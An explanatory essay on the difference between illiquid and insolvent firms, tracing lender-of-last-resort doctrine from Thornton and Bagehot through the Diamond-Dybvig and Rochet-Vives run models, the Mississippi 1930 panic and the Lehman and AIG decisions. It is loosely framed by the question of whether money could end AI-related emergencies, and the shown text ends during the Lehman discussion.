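# Liquidity versus solvency: which AI emergencies money can stop and which it cannot

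## What do illiquid and insolvent mean, and what did Bagehot advise?

A firm is illiquid when it cannot pay what is due now, though its assets may be worth more than its debts. It is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth, even if they are sold without haste. A loan can carry an illiquid firm until its own money comes in, but it leaves an insolvent firm with the same shortfall and one more creditor. Central banks have used loans to stop banking panics since the nineteenth century, and sometimes the promise of more lending has been enough. In May 1866, during a panic in the City of London, the British government allowed the Bank of England to issue banknotes beyond the limit set by its stock of gold. Sowerbutts, Schneebalg and Hubert (2016), in *The demise of Overend Gurney*, report that this restored confidence in the money market, and that the Bank never had to issue the extra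 notes.

Could money end an emergency caused by AI in the same way? The emergency might be a developer losing its investors, a crash in the financial markets, an outage in payment software, or a physical harm such as the release of a pathogen. Some of these resemble a bank panic much more than others. Economists developed the theory of emergency lending for banks, and very few people have applied it to AI, so any answer has to start from what is known about banks.

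### One small bank in three conditions

A hypothetical small bank has assets of 100 (in millions of any currency), made up of 10 in cash and 90 in loans to local businesses, which will repay over five years. Depositors supplied 92 and can withdraw it on any day. The other 8 is the bank's capital, which is what the owners would have left if the bank collected every loan and repaid every depositor. Capital is the difference between the bank's assets and what it owes, not a separate store of cash. Losses reduce the bank's capital before they affect depositors.

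| Condition of the bank | Cash | Loans, valued without haste | Deposits | Capital | Withdrawals wanted today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid and solvent | 10 | 90 | 92 | 8 | 4 |
| Illiquid but solvent | 10 | 90 | 92 | 8 | 30 |
| Insolvent but still liquid | 10 | 70 | 92 | −12 | 4 |

On an ordinary day depositors take out 4, and the bank pays from its cash. Suppose a rumour leads depositors to demand 30. The loans are unchanged and the bank still owns more than it owes, but it must find 20 beyond its cash by closing time. It could sell loans, but a buyer who knows the bank is desperate and has no time to inspect the borrowers might offer only 60 for every 100 of loans. At that price the bank must sell loans worth 33 to raise 20, and the loss of 13 exceeds its capital, so the hurried sale makes a solvent bank insolvent.

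The bank can avoid the sale by borrowing 20. It pledges some of its business loans as collateral, which the lender may keep if the bank does not repay, and pays its depositors with the borrowed cash. It ends the day with loans of 90, deposits of 62, a debt of 20 and the same capital of 8 it had in the morning.

The depositors in this example have started a run, in which creditors rush to withdraw because each fears that others will withdraw first. *Fighting the Last War* (Grossman and Rockoff, 2015) traces the danger to the ordinary practice of keeping cash against only some deposits, which leaves every bank unable to pay everyone at once. In a modern run, people want central-bank money, which consists of the notes a central bank issues and the balances commercial banks hold with it. A deposit in a commercial bank is only a promise to pay that money. A central bank whose money is not tied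 to gold can create as much of it as creditors demand. The Bank of England in the 1860s could run short because it had to pay out gold for its notes.

In the last row of the table, 20 of the loans have gone bad, leaving the bank with assets of 80 against deposits of 92. It still has cash and little to pay out, so it may stay open for months before anyone notices. A loan of 20 would add 20 to both its cash and its debts, leaving the gap of 12 unchanged. A capital injection, which is money given in return for ownership, would close the gap. An injection of 12 would bring the bank's assets level with its debts, and 20 would restore the old cushion of 8. But an investor who paid in 20 would own a bank with capital of 8, an immediate paper loss of 12. Somebody has to bear that loss, and lending only delays the decision about who does.

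### Thornton and the failure of Overend, Gurney

Henry Thornton, a London banker and member of Parliament, described in *An Enquiry into the Nature and Effects of the Paper Credit* (1802) how panic spread among English provincial banks, which issued their own notes. Many holders of the small notes could not tell a strong issuer from a weak one, so in good times people accepted all the notes more or less alike, and in an alarm they distrusted them all almost equally. One failure would set off runs on neighbouring banks unless a large quantity of gold arrived quickly. Even people whom Thornton called "respectable, prudent, and, ultimately, very solvent" had to stop payment.

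Only the Bank of England could supply the missing money, and Thornton thought it had been too reluctant. In 1793 it turned away some large country banks because they could not offer approved London securities, and important failures followed at once. But Thornton thought relief should be neither so prompt and generous that it spared those who had mismanaged their business, nor so scanty and slow that it deeply harmed the general interest. He admitted that the Bank would often find this balance very hard to strike, because every large borrower in distress would claim that rescuing it served the general interest, however ruinous its affairs.

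Goodhart (1999), in *Myths About the Lender of Last Resort*, finds that Thornton had already set out most of the later doctrine. A lender of last resort is an institution, normally the central bank, that lends in a panic when nobody else will. Lacker (2024), in *Last-Resort Lending*, credits a French version of the term, *dernier resort*, to the merchant banker Francis Baring in 1797, and the English phrase to the economist Ralph Hawtrey in 1932.

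The case of Overend, Gurney and Company, the largest discount house in London, fixed the doctrine in British minds. Discount houses dealt in bills of exchange, which are written promises to pay a fixed sum on a later date. A holder who wanted cash sooner sold the bill for a little less than its face value, so a £10 bill might fetch £9.50. This trade was profitable, but from about 1859 the firm also made careless long-term loans to shipping lines, ironworks and railways. Sowerbutts and colleagues list about a dozen of its riskier borrowers, who together owed £3.5 million; by 1865 those debts were worth an estimated £0.7 million. From late 1860 the firm lost an average of half a million pounds a year, and it later emerged that it had been insolvent by £4 million to £5 million on a balance sheet of around £20 million. Like the bank in the last row of the table, it went on paying its creditors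 while insolvent, and in 1865 it sold shares to the public.

On 9 May 1866 a court ruled that the firm could not collect a debt from a railway company, and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The partners asked the Bank of England for help, and the Bank sent a small committee to look at the books and then refused. At half past three the next afternoon the firm suspended payment. The news set off a scramble for funds in the City, according to Schneider's *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis*. The Bank lent to everyone else on a scale it had never attempted before. Within three days its cash fell from 16 per cent of its assets to 2 per cent, and it raised its interest rate to 10 per cent. The governor afterwards told the Bank's shareholders that everyone who offered proper security had received help.

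Historians give different reasons for the Bank's refusal to lend to Overend. Sowerbutts and colleagues cite the firm's insolvency. Grossman and Rockoff write that it lacked adequate security, and *The Crisis of 1866* attributes the refusal to bills that did not meet the Bank's standard eligibility rules. These explanations are compatible, since a firm that has lost that much money is likely to be short of good bills too. But examining the borrower is different from examining its bills, and the same ambiguity appears in later readings of Bagehot.

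### Bagehot's advice

Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, had followed the crisis closely. Seven years later, in *Lombard Street*, he set out what the Bank of England should do in the next one. The usual summary, known as Bagehot's rule, is to lend freely in a panic, at a high rate, against good collateral. His own text has two rules. The Bank should charge a very high rate of interest, and at that rate it should lend on all good banking securities, "as largely as the public ask for them".

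Bagehot wanted the Bank to lend this widely because news of a refusal spreads the alarm that lending is supposed to calm. If the Bank turns away one merchant who has brought good security, the whole money market hears of it within half an hour, and everyone who holds similar security doubts whether they can raise cash on it. Refusing bad security does no such harm, he thought, because the "unsound" were a feeble minority who were afraid even to look frightened. The Bank therefore need not make any loan on which it would lose in the end.

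Bagehot disagreed with the Bank's directors who believed that it could keep its reserve and let others fail. If the Bank stopped buying new bills, the merchants who owed money on old ones could not pay, because they had been counting on fresh credit. If it tried to sell securities, it would find no buyers, because in a panic buyers could borrow only from the Bank. The other banks also kept their own reserves on deposit at the Bank, and would be unlikely to leave them there if it let them fail. Bagehot conceded that lending might not save the Bank, but he argued that nothing else could. He had a precedent in the panic of 1825, when the Bank at first lent as little as possible and the country came, in one minister's phrase, within a day of barter. The panic subsided after the Bank began lending in ways it had never used before.

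Bagehot's advice assumes that bad business is a tiny fraction of all business. He had in mind the failure of one firm and the fear it causes among others. Sowerbutts and colleagues point out that he was not considering a crisis in which many firms are in trouble from a common cause. In such a crisis, unsound firms are no longer a small minority, and a lender who accepts the usual collateral may end up holding a great deal of it.

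### Testing the security or testing the borrower

Modern accounts often add the condition that the central bank should lend only to firms that are illiquid but solvent. Le Maux (2021), in *Bagehot for Central Bankers*, finds no such condition in a strict reading of Bagehot. Bagehot did write of calming the alarm of "solvent merchants and bankers", but he described the sound people as those with good security to offer. He considered security good if, in ordinary times, lenders commonly accepted it and could easily turn it into cash. For instance, he thought the Bank of England should lend on the bonds of the great railways, which seemed to him "less liable to unforeseen accidents than the strange Empire of India", whose bonds the Bank already took.

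Goodhart explains why this was workable. If the merchant who had originally promised to pay a bill was good for the money, the Bank would be repaid when the bill fell due, whatever had become in the meantime of the firm that brought it in. The Bank had no good measure of that firm's balance sheet and, for this purpose, did not need one. (Whether a modern central bank can tell an illiquid firm from an insolvent one in the middle of a crisis is a dispute of its own.)

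The two tests can give opposite results. If depositors at the insolvent bank in the table demand 30, the bank can still pass Bagehot's test, because it owns plenty of sound loans. It can pledge some of them, borrow 20 and pay. The lender is safe, but the depositors who stayed are worse off. The shortfall of 12, which had been spread over deposits of 92, now falls on the remaining 62, so their loss rises from 13 per cent to 19 per cent. A test of the borrower's solvency would have prevented this, which is a fair reason for the later addition, although someone then has to judge the bank's solvency in an afternoon.

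### The high rate

Commentators often call Bagehot's high rate a penalty rate. Goodhart had a research assistant search *Lombard Street*, and none of its four uses of "penalty" or "penal" concerned the price of emergency loans. Bagehot did call the rate "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity". He wanted it raised early to deter nervous people from borrowing as a precaution and draining a limited reserve before those in real need could borrow.

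A second reading, now common, is that the high rate punishes banks for having taken risks and so discourages them from taking more. This would address moral hazard, the tendency of people who expect a rescue to be less careful. Le Maux argues that Bagehot mentioned moral hazard only in passing and never tied it to the interest rate, and Bagehot's wording about the "fine" supports that argument.

Le Maux and Goodhart differ over how high Bagehot wanted the lending rate to be. Le Maux takes him to mean a rate above the market's. Goodhart thinks it had to exceed the rate before the panic, but not necessarily the market rate during it. The difference may matter little at the worst point of a panic. By Bagehot's account, at the worst of the 1866 panic nobody could borrow even £50,000 of new money against government bonds except from the Bank, so there was hardly a market rate to compare with the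 Bank's.

A solvent borrower can bear the fine. The small bank that borrows 20 at 10 per cent for twelve weeks, the length of time the rate stayed there in 1866, pays less than half a unit in interest, against the 13 it would have lost by selling its loans in a hurry. The objections that Le Maux collects mostly concern the effects on everyone else. A very high rate at the central bank raises rates across the market and lowers the price of securities, which weakens firms that were sound, and lenders may take each increase as a sign that conditions are worsening. Thomas Tooke, an economist of the generation before Bagehot, had preferred a moderate rate for such reasons. Bagehot's case for the fine was also strongest when the reserve was gold and could run out, and is somewhat weaker for a central bank that can create the money it lends.

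Bagehot also wanted the Bank to make its policy known beforehand, a point the usual summary leaves out. He thought uncertainty about whether it would lend, and on what, itself caused terror. Thomson Hankey, a director and former governor of the Bank, called the idea that bankers could count on such help "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached" in the monetary or banking world, because it would excuse them from keeping money available themselves. Bagehot replied that Hankey was arguing about how the system ought to be. As things stood, the Bank of England held the country's only store of unused cash, so in a panic the loans would have to come from there.

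## Why does central-bank money stop a run?

Bagehot knew from experience that lending could end a panic, but he had no formal account of why depositors would run on a sound bank. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) gave one in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. In their model, a run can destroy a bank even when nothing is wrong with its investments. The usual numerical example comes from Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, and is simple enough to check by hand.

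### A hundred depositors and two outcomes

A hundred people each have 1 to invest. Their only option is a project that pays 2 for every 1 invested if it runs to maturity. An investor who stops it halfway gets back only the original 1. Everyone knows that 25 of the hundred will need their money halfway through, but nobody knows in advance which 25. They cannot insure against this need because an insurer could not verify who really had it.

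People who invest alone get 1 if they need the money early and 2 if they do not. A bank can narrow this gap. It takes 1 from each of 100 people, starts 100 projects, and promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws halfway. Those who wait share what is left. If only the 25 people who need their money early withdraw, the bank stops 32 projects to pay them. The other 68 projects mature and yield 136, or 1.813 for each of the 75 people who waited.

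This lowers the average payment from 1.75 to 1.68, but cautious people still prefer it because it pays more in the case where they are worst off. Diamond assumes that a person who receives c gets a satisfaction of 1 − 1/c, so average satisfaction is 0.391 with the deposit and 0.375 with the project held alone. An early payment of 1.28 is the best possible for people with these preferences.

But the bank has now promised 1.28 on demand to each of 100 people, a total of 128, and it could raise only 100 by stopping every project. If n people withdraw, the bank stops 1.28n projects, and each person who waits receives 2(100 − 1.28n)/(100 − n).

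| Depositors who withdraw halfway | Projects left running | Value at maturity | Payment to each who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.0 | 136.0 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 36.0 | 72.0 | 1.44 |
| 56 | 28.3 | 56.6 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 27.0 | 54.1 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once more than about 56 people withdraw, waiting pays less than the 1.28 a depositor can get by withdrawing now. A depositor who expects 50 withdrawals should therefore wait, but one who expects 60 should withdraw, even if they don't need the money. If everybody expects a rush, they all try to withdraw, and the bank pays 78 people in full and has almost nothing left for the other 22.

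Economists call a set of choices an equilibrium when nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. This bank has two equilibria, a calm one and a run, and the projects are equally good in both. In the run, depositors receive 1 on average, and some receive nothing, so they would have done better without the bank.

A slight doubt is not enough to start a run. A depositor who expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still does better by waiting. Diamond argues that a run needs some event that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen, such as a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. Even readers who know the story is false may sensibly withdraw, because they expect other readers to believe it. A queue on the street can have the same effect, so a bank benefits from a lobby large enough to keep the queue inside.

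### The same loan in two cases

Diamond mentions central-bank lending only briefly, but his example can be extended to include it. Suppose all 100 depositors demand their money. The bank stops 32 projects to pay the 25 who need it now. The other 75 could wait, but they are frightened and together demand 96. The central bank lends the bank 96 and takes the remaining 68 projects as collateral. Those projects run to maturity and yield 136, so the bank can repay the loan and have 40 left. The 75 gave up that 40, about 0.53 each, by withdrawing early. The central bank could have charged up to about 42 per cent interest and still been repaid in full.

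The central bank can lend 96, even though stopping all 68 projects would raise only 68, because the 75 have no use for goods yet. They want something that will hold its value until they do, and newly created money will serve. If they tried to spend it at once, prices would rise, because the projects would not have produced anything to buy. Diamond and Dybvig therefore count money creation as a tax on everyone who holds money.

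If the projects will pay only 1.2 each at maturity, the central bank still ends the panic by lending the same 96 against the same 68 projects. But the projects yield only 81.6, so the central bank loses 14.4. The depositors have left with 1.28 each, and the central bank has taken over a loss that existed before it lent.

The depositors also had better reason to run this time. At a return of 1.2, someone who waited would receive only 1.09 even if nobody panicked, so it made sense to leave with 1.28 whatever the others did. The dividing line is a return of about 1.41, where the 68 projects yield 96. That is enough to repay the loan or, if nobody panicked, to pay 75 patient depositors 1.28 each. In this example, then, the lender gets its money back in exactly the cases where the depositors' only reason to run is the fear that others will.

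### When a solvent bank cannot borrow

A model with two possible outcomes cannot predict which will happen, so it is hard to base policy on it. Another objection is that the model leaves out other banks. In 1988, the economists Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King argued that well-informed lenders in a modern money market can recognise a solvent bank and will lend to it. If so, the central bank only needs to keep enough money in the market as a whole. In *Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort* (2004), Rochet and Vives try to answer both objections.

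The bank in the model borrows from professional fund managers, who decide whether to renew their deposits or withdraw. In an example with invented figures, the bank owes the managers 100 and holds 10 in cash and a set of loans. If nobody withdraws early, it can repay everyone as long as the loans turn out to be worth at least 90. But if it has to sell loans in a hurry, it gets only 80 per cent of their value, because buyers suspect that it is selling its worst ones. Each manager would rather renew, and withdraws only if they think the bank's chance of failure is above 30 per cent.

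If the loans are worth less than 90, the bank fails whatever the managers do. If they are worth more than 112.5, it survives even if every manager withdraws, because selling loans worth 112.5 raises the 90 it needs beyond its cash. Between those values, its survival depends on how many managers withdraw. If all the managers knew exactly what the loans were worth, two outcomes would again be possible in this range.

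Rochet and Vives assume instead that each manager has a private and slightly inaccurate estimate. Managers with very bad estimates withdraw whatever the others do, and managers with very good ones renew. Managers with slightly less extreme estimates take this into account when they decide, and those with still less extreme estimates take those decisions into account in turn. If the private estimates are accurate enough, this reasoning leads to a single cut-off, below which managers withdraw and above which they renew.

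A manager whose estimate falls exactly on the cut-off cannot tell how many other managers have worse estimates. In the simplest version of the model, this manager considers every share of withdrawals, from none to all, equally likely. If the bank can survive withdrawals of up to 70 per cent, the manager sees a 30 per cent chance of failure and is undecided. That bank has loans worth 105 and cash of 10. To pay out 70, it uses the cash and sells loans worth 75 for 60. It is left with loans worth 30 and deposits of 30.

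So the bank fails if its loans are worth less than 105, although it would have been able to pay everyone at any value down to 90. Between 90 and 105 it is solvent and still cannot raise enough money. In general the bank fails below a value of

R* = Rs × [1 + λ(1 − γ − m)/(1 − m)],

where Rs is the value at which it is just solvent (0.90 per unit of loans here), λ measures the cost of a hurried sale (0.25), γ is the chance of failure that makes managers withdraw (0.3), and m is the ratio of cash to deposits (0.1). If m is as high as 1 − γ, only insolvent banks fail. In this example the bank would have to hold cash equal to 70 per cent of its deposits, and would earn very little.

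This also answers Goodfriend and King. The bank in the model can sell assets or borrow in a working market, but the market price includes a discount for the risk of buying bad loans, and that discount is large enough to make some solvent banks fail.

A central bank can narrow the range in which a solvent bank fails by lending at an interest rate below the cost of a hurried sale. At 5 per cent, the range shrinks from 90–105 to 90–93. Removing it completely requires a rate close to zero, so Rochet and Vives recommend a very low rate, whereas Bagehot wanted a very high one. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the usual arguments for a high rate, such as discouraging banks from borrowing unnecessarily. They also assume that the central bank knows what the bank's loans are worth. If it has only a rough estimate, it will sometimes lend to an insolvent bank, and taxpayers may lose money.

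If the central bank makes a very precise public statement about the bank, all the managers have the same information, and the model again has more than one outcome, including a run. Rochet and Vives suggest this as one possible reason why Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, made famously vague statements.

### Promises, guarantees and loans

Diamond and Dybvig's bank can defend itself by announcing that it will pay the first 25 people who come to withdraw and then close the counter until the projects mature. Anyone who waits will receive 1.813, however many others try to leave, so only the 25 who need money come and the bank doesn't have to turn anyone away. The threat works less well when the number of people in real need varies, because the bank may turn some of them away. American banks often suspended withdrawals in this way before the country had deposit insurance,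 and the practice was unpopular.

Deposit insurance relies on the same logic. A government promises every depositor 1.28 halfway or 1.813 at maturity, whatever the others do. The 75 who can wait have no reason to leave, so the bank has enough for everyone and the government pays nothing. Depositors believe the promise because a government can tax people or create money afterwards. A private insurer can do neither, so it must hold reserves large enough to cover a disaster. A central bank's promise to lend can work the same way. If depositors are sure that the 96 is available, they have no reason to demand it. This would explain why the Bank of England never had to issue the extra notes that the government had allowed in 1866.

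With a loan, the depositors take their cash and the lender holds a claim on the projects. With a guarantee, the depositors leave their money in the bank, and the guarantor pays only if the bank later cannot repay them. If the projects return 2, neither the loan nor the guarantee costs the government anything.

If each project returned only 1.2, a lender who knew this and insisted on good collateral would advance no more than 81.6 against the 68 projects. That would pay 63 of the 75 frightened depositors in full. The last dozen would get little or nothing, so everyone would keep rushing to withdraw first. A guarantee would stop the run, because depositors would be certain of 1.813 if they waited and would get only 1.28 if they withdrew now. But the guarantor would have promised 136 on projects that yield 81.6, and would have to find the other 54.4.

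Judge (2019), in *Guarantor of Last Resort*, similarly argues that in real crises a guarantee is one of the few measures that can stop a run whatever its cause, but that the losses remain. Once the panic has stopped, officials may be tempted to put off dealing with them. Judge proposes a law that would let the US Treasury Secretary issue emergency guarantees, all of which would expire within two years of the first use of the power. The time limit is meant to make officials find the losses and decide who will bear them.

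Diamond and Dybvig think a lender of last resort is less credible than deposit insurance when a bank's assets are risky. If the central bank must always lend, banks can take the same risks together and expect a joint rescue. If it may refuse, depositors can run just because they expect a refusal. Deposit insurance prevents that kind of run because the law requires the government to pay. But it doesn't stop banks from taking risks. An article from Chicago Booth explains that a bank with insured depositors can make risky loans without fear of a run.

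### Mississippi in 1930

Models like these predict that lending in a panic will save some banks. The prediction is hard to check against history because central banks lend most when conditions are worst. Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, avoided this problem by studying Mississippi. The organisers of the Federal Reserve had drawn a district boundary through the middle of the state, putting the southern half under the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and the northern half under the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

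The Atlanta and St. Louis Feds had opposite views on emergency lending, and neither had chosen its policy with Mississippi in mind. Atlanta followed Bagehot's rule and had rushed cash to banks in four earlier panics. St. Louis held that credit should shrink in a recession, because a smaller volume of business needs less of it. It also required banks to hand over two dollars of their most liquid assets for every dollar they borrowed.

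In November 1930 Caldwell and Company, a financial group in Nashville, collapsed and set off bank runs in several states. The panic reached Mississippi on 19 December, after state officials closed three banks. Soon 49 institutions had closed, and deposits across the state fell by nearly 30 per cent in a season when they usually rose. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's lending to banks across its district rose to 40 per cent above its level before Caldwell's collapse, while lending by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis fell.

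The table gives the percentage of Mississippi banks that suspended business, even for a day, and the percentage that closed for good and went into liquidation.

| Year from July | Suspended, Atlanta half | Suspended, St. Louis half | Liquidated, Atlanta half | Liquidated, St. Louis half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 1930–31 (panic) | 14.2 | 39.5 | 7.1 | 18.6 |
| 1931–32 | 14.9 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
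| 1932–33 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

Before the panic, the southern banks were doing worse than the northern ones, but during the panic year the northern banks suspended at almost three times the southern rate. In July 1931 St. Louis relaxed its rules and began to lend more freely, and from then on the two halves had similar results. The difference during the panic also appears among banks close to the boundary, where farming and business were much the same on both sides. Richardson and Troost searched newspapers, state reports and Federal Reserve records for another cause that could have struck only the north for those ten weeks, and found none.

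Atlanta's loans seem to have saved solvent banks rather than postponed the failure of insolvent ones. If the banks had been insolvent, many of them should have failed over the next two years, but southern banks went into liquidation at slightly lower rates than northern ones in both years. Borrowers also repaid the loans, and Atlanta made a profit on them.

Reports on the closed banks are consistent with the idea that solvent banks closed because they could not raise cash. Examiners had judged the assets good at 37 of the 67 northern banks that suspended during the panic, but at only 3 of the 12 southern ones. Receivers in the north had far more assets to sell, and the assets left after the first sales fetched 80 per cent of the examiners' estimates, compared with 99 per cent in the south. The damage also spread beyond banking. Between 1929 and 1933, the number of wholesale firms fell by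 35 per cent in the north and 18 per cent in the south.

This evidence comes from one panic in one farming state. The similar figures after 1931 show that the two halves of the state were comparable, but not what lending does for banks with large losses, because by then both districts were lending. Jalil (2012), in *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression*, repeated the comparison in counties along the border of the Atlanta district and found that Atlanta's policies reduced suspensions by 32 to 48 per cent. On the separate question of how often runs destroy healthy banks, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, find that the American banks destroyed by runs between 1863 and 1934 were mostly weak already.

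### Four conditions for a rescue with money

The loan of 96 works because the example meets four conditions, which can be found by changing its features one at a time. An emergency has to meet all four before money alone can end it. Diamond and Dybvig do not list these conditions, which are inferred from their model, but they can be applied to emergencies that don't involve banks.

Central-bank money can stop a run only if expectations cause the damage. When the projects return 2, depositors lose only if more than 56 of them withdraw, and most of those withdraw only because they expect others to. If they all believed that the bank would survive, it would. When the projects return 1.2, confidence cannot help, because waiting is a bad choice even if nobody panics. Diamond and Dybvig note that this kind of panic can happen to any firm that funds slow projects with short-term debt, because each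 lender may refuse to renew for fear that the others will refuse.

The rescuer must also be able to create what people are demanding. The central bank in the example can produce 96 at once because the depositors will accept its money. A Cato Institute critique of the model describes a run in which depositors wanted gold instead. According to the historian Barrie Wigmore, Americans in early 1933 withdrew money from banks they thought sound because they expected the new president to devalue the dollar and wanted to get gold before he did. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York could not create gold and was running short of it, so it urged the government to close every bank in the country. A central bank has the same problem when its country's banks owe foreign currency, which it cannot create. Rochet and Vives apply their model to that case, with the country's foreign reserves in place of the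 bank's cash, and conclude that the country may need an international lender.

The assets have to keep their value because the lender is repaid from them. The 68 projects easily cover the loan at a return of 2, just cover it at 1.41, and leave the lender 14.4 short at 1.2. In the example, this condition and the one about expectations fail at the same point. In practice they can fail at different points, because a bank can have real losses and also suffer a panic that makes them worse. A loan might then stop the panic, but somebody would still have to absorb the losses.

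Finally, help must arrive in time. Suppose the central bank hesitates while the bank stops projects to pay the people in the queue. After 50 withdrawals, 36 projects are left, and they will yield 72. The other 50 depositors want 64, so a loan is still safe. After 57 withdrawals, the remaining projects will yield 54.1, but the remaining depositors want 55.0. The bank was solvent when the run began, but stopping so many good projects has made it insolvent. From then on, any loan large enough to pay everyone will lose money, and after 79 withdrawals there is nothing left to lend against. A government could still compensate the depositors, but no payment can restart a stopped project. If the run stops all 68 of the projects that should have matured, the extra 68 they would have earned is lost for good.

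## Can anyone tell illiquid from insolvent during a crisis?

In the run model, everyone knows from the start what the bank's projects will pay. A central bank asked for help on a Sunday night doesn't know this, and it has to decide before the markets open. If it is to lend only to banks that are illiquid but solvent, someone has to identify them by then.

### Goodhart's objection

Goodhart calls it a myth that central banks can generally tell illiquid banks from insolvent ones. A modern bank that runs short of cash borrows first from other banks, usually more cheaply than it could from the central bank. It turns to the central bank only when those lenders refuse, and by then it has probably pledged most of its good collateral elsewhere. The other lenders refuse because they doubt its solvency, so the request for help is a reason for suspicion. A high rate on central-bank loans makes the problem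 worse because it encourages banks to exhaust every other source first.

One exception came in November 1985, when a computer fault at the Bank of New York let the bank pay for the government bonds it bought but not collect money for the ones it sold. The bank was plainly solvent, and other banks held the missing cash, but no single bank could safely lend so much and they had no time to organise a group loan. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the money overnight. Goodhart considers the case so unusual that it only confirms the general pattern.

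Suspicion would matter less if the central bank could check whether a bank is solvent. It may be able to estimate the value of traded securities quickly, but complex derivatives are much harder to value, and in a crisis prices swing and buyers disappear. A bank's solvency can also depend on whether the central bank, or anyone else, will lend to it. The small bank in the first section stayed solvent if it could borrow, but not if it had to sell its loans in a hurry.

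Goodhart and Lastra (2023) add in *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard* that insolvency has degrees. Some firms are insolvent whatever markets do, some will become insolvent only if markets get worse, and some will become insolvent unless they change their policies or get lucky. European Union law lets authorities act when a bank is "failing or likely to fail". This covers both a bank that owes more than it owns and one that cannot pay on time, so the authorities don't have to tell the two apart.

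One proposal would separate illiquid banks from insolvent ones by how quickly they repay. A bank could borrow in secret, at slightly more than the market rate, against collateral it had already placed with the central bank. The loan would start out secret because banks otherwise put off borrowing until it is too late to help, for fear of looking desperate. A bank that was only illiquid should be able to repay within about a month. After that the rate would rise by perhaps one percentage point, and later the central bank would make the loan public. The lender still couldn't tell on the first night which kind of bank it was lending to, but the scheme would limit how long an insolvent bank could pass for an illiquid one.

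Goodhart would still let central banks lend to individual banks. He thinks some applicants are so clearly unsound that the central bank should refuse them. For the doubtful ones, he falls back on Bagehot's test of the collateral.

### What good collateral leaves undecided

Under Bagehot's test, the lender only has to value the assets offered as collateral, and it can protect itself by lending somewhat less than they are worth. Valuing those assets is much quicker than valuing a whole bank, at least when they are standard securities.

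But the test protects only the lender. When the insolvent bank in the first section borrowed against its good loans, the depositors who stayed lost more. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* objects to such loans for this reason. Short-term creditors leave with the cash, the central bank has first claim on the pledged assets, and long-term bondholders get whatever remains. On this view, elected officials should decide who bears the losses. The article also argues that an insolvent bank's losses usually grow while it stays open. Once people learn that the central bank lends to insolvent banks, they will suspect every bank that borrows, and sound banks will avoid borrowing.

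This is why Tucker (2024), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, still includes lending "to sound firms" when he summarises Bagehot's principles. A central bank that follows his version has to judge whether a borrower is solvent, which the collateral rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Lehman Brothers and AIG

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve refused to rescue Lehman Brothers for lack of collateral, then lent to another large firm two days later. Lehman, an investment bank with assets of about $600 billion, paid for many of them with short-term loans that were secured on securities and had to be renewed constantly. After Lehman lost heavily on real estate, its lenders stopped lending to it in the week of 8 September, and by Friday it had almost no cash.

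Over the weekend officials tried to arrange a sale of Lehman to the British bank Barclays. Baxter (2010), who was the New York Fed's general counsel, recounts in *Too Big to Fail* that a group of private banks agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's hard-to-sell assets. The deal collapsed because Barclays could not guarantee Lehman's trading debts without a shareholder vote, and the British authorities would not waive that requirement. Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, 15 September. On Tuesday the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurance group AIG.

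American law allowed the Fed to lend to firms like Lehman Brothers in unusual circumstances if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank that made it. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Too Big to Fail* (2010), Fed chairman Ben Bernanke explained under oath why the Fed had not rescued Lehman. He had been told that its creditors were demanding far more than its collateral could support. He said a loan would have paid off fleeing creditors, but the firm would still have failed and taxpayers would have lost tens of billions of dollars. A lender can sometimes lend against a firm's value as a working business, he said, but Lehman's value was "melting away" as customers and staff left.

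According to Baxter, AIG could offer shares in its sound retail insurance companies as collateral, and these covered the whole loan. The shares were worth that much because the insurers were operating businesses, and the loan helped to keep them operating. Nobody knows how much of Lehman's business a loan would have preserved. The Fed's decisions on AIG and Lehman therefore rested partly on the kind of judgement that Goodhart thinks a central bank cannot make reliably.

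Ball (2016) argues in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* that Lehman had enough collateral. At the end of August, Lehman reported $28 billion more in assets than in debts. Other financial firms thought it had overvalued its doubtful assets by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put the true figure between −$2 billion and +$13 billion. But market prices were depressed, so Ball thinks Lehman was probably solvent if its assets are valued at what they would eventually pay.

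Ball's argument about collateral starts with an extreme run. Lehman owed about $570 billion, of which $115 billion was unsecured debt not due for at least a year. If every other creditor had left at once, it would have needed $455 billion, and it had about $570 billion of assets to pledge. He estimates that in practice $88 billion would have kept Lehman open for weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed already accepted as collateral from investment banks. A later version, *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support* (Ball 2018), puts the last two figures at $84 billion and $114 billion.

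Money and Banking finds Ball's view of Lehman's solvency too hopeful. Lehman had spent months looking for investors around the world, and of those who saw its books, only Barclays wanted to buy. The article cites William Cline and Joseph Gagnon's estimate that Lehman's debts exceeded its assets by $100 billion to $200 billion. The table below applies Ball's extreme run to both views, in billions of dollars. It generously assumes that the Fed would accept every asset at full value.

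| Assets minus debts | Assets | Cash needed in the extreme run | Collateral beyond the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0 (Ball) | 570 | 455 | 115 |
| −100 (Cline and Gagnon, smaller gap) | 470 | 455 | 15 |
| −200 (Cline and Gagnon, larger gap) | 370 | 455 | −85 |

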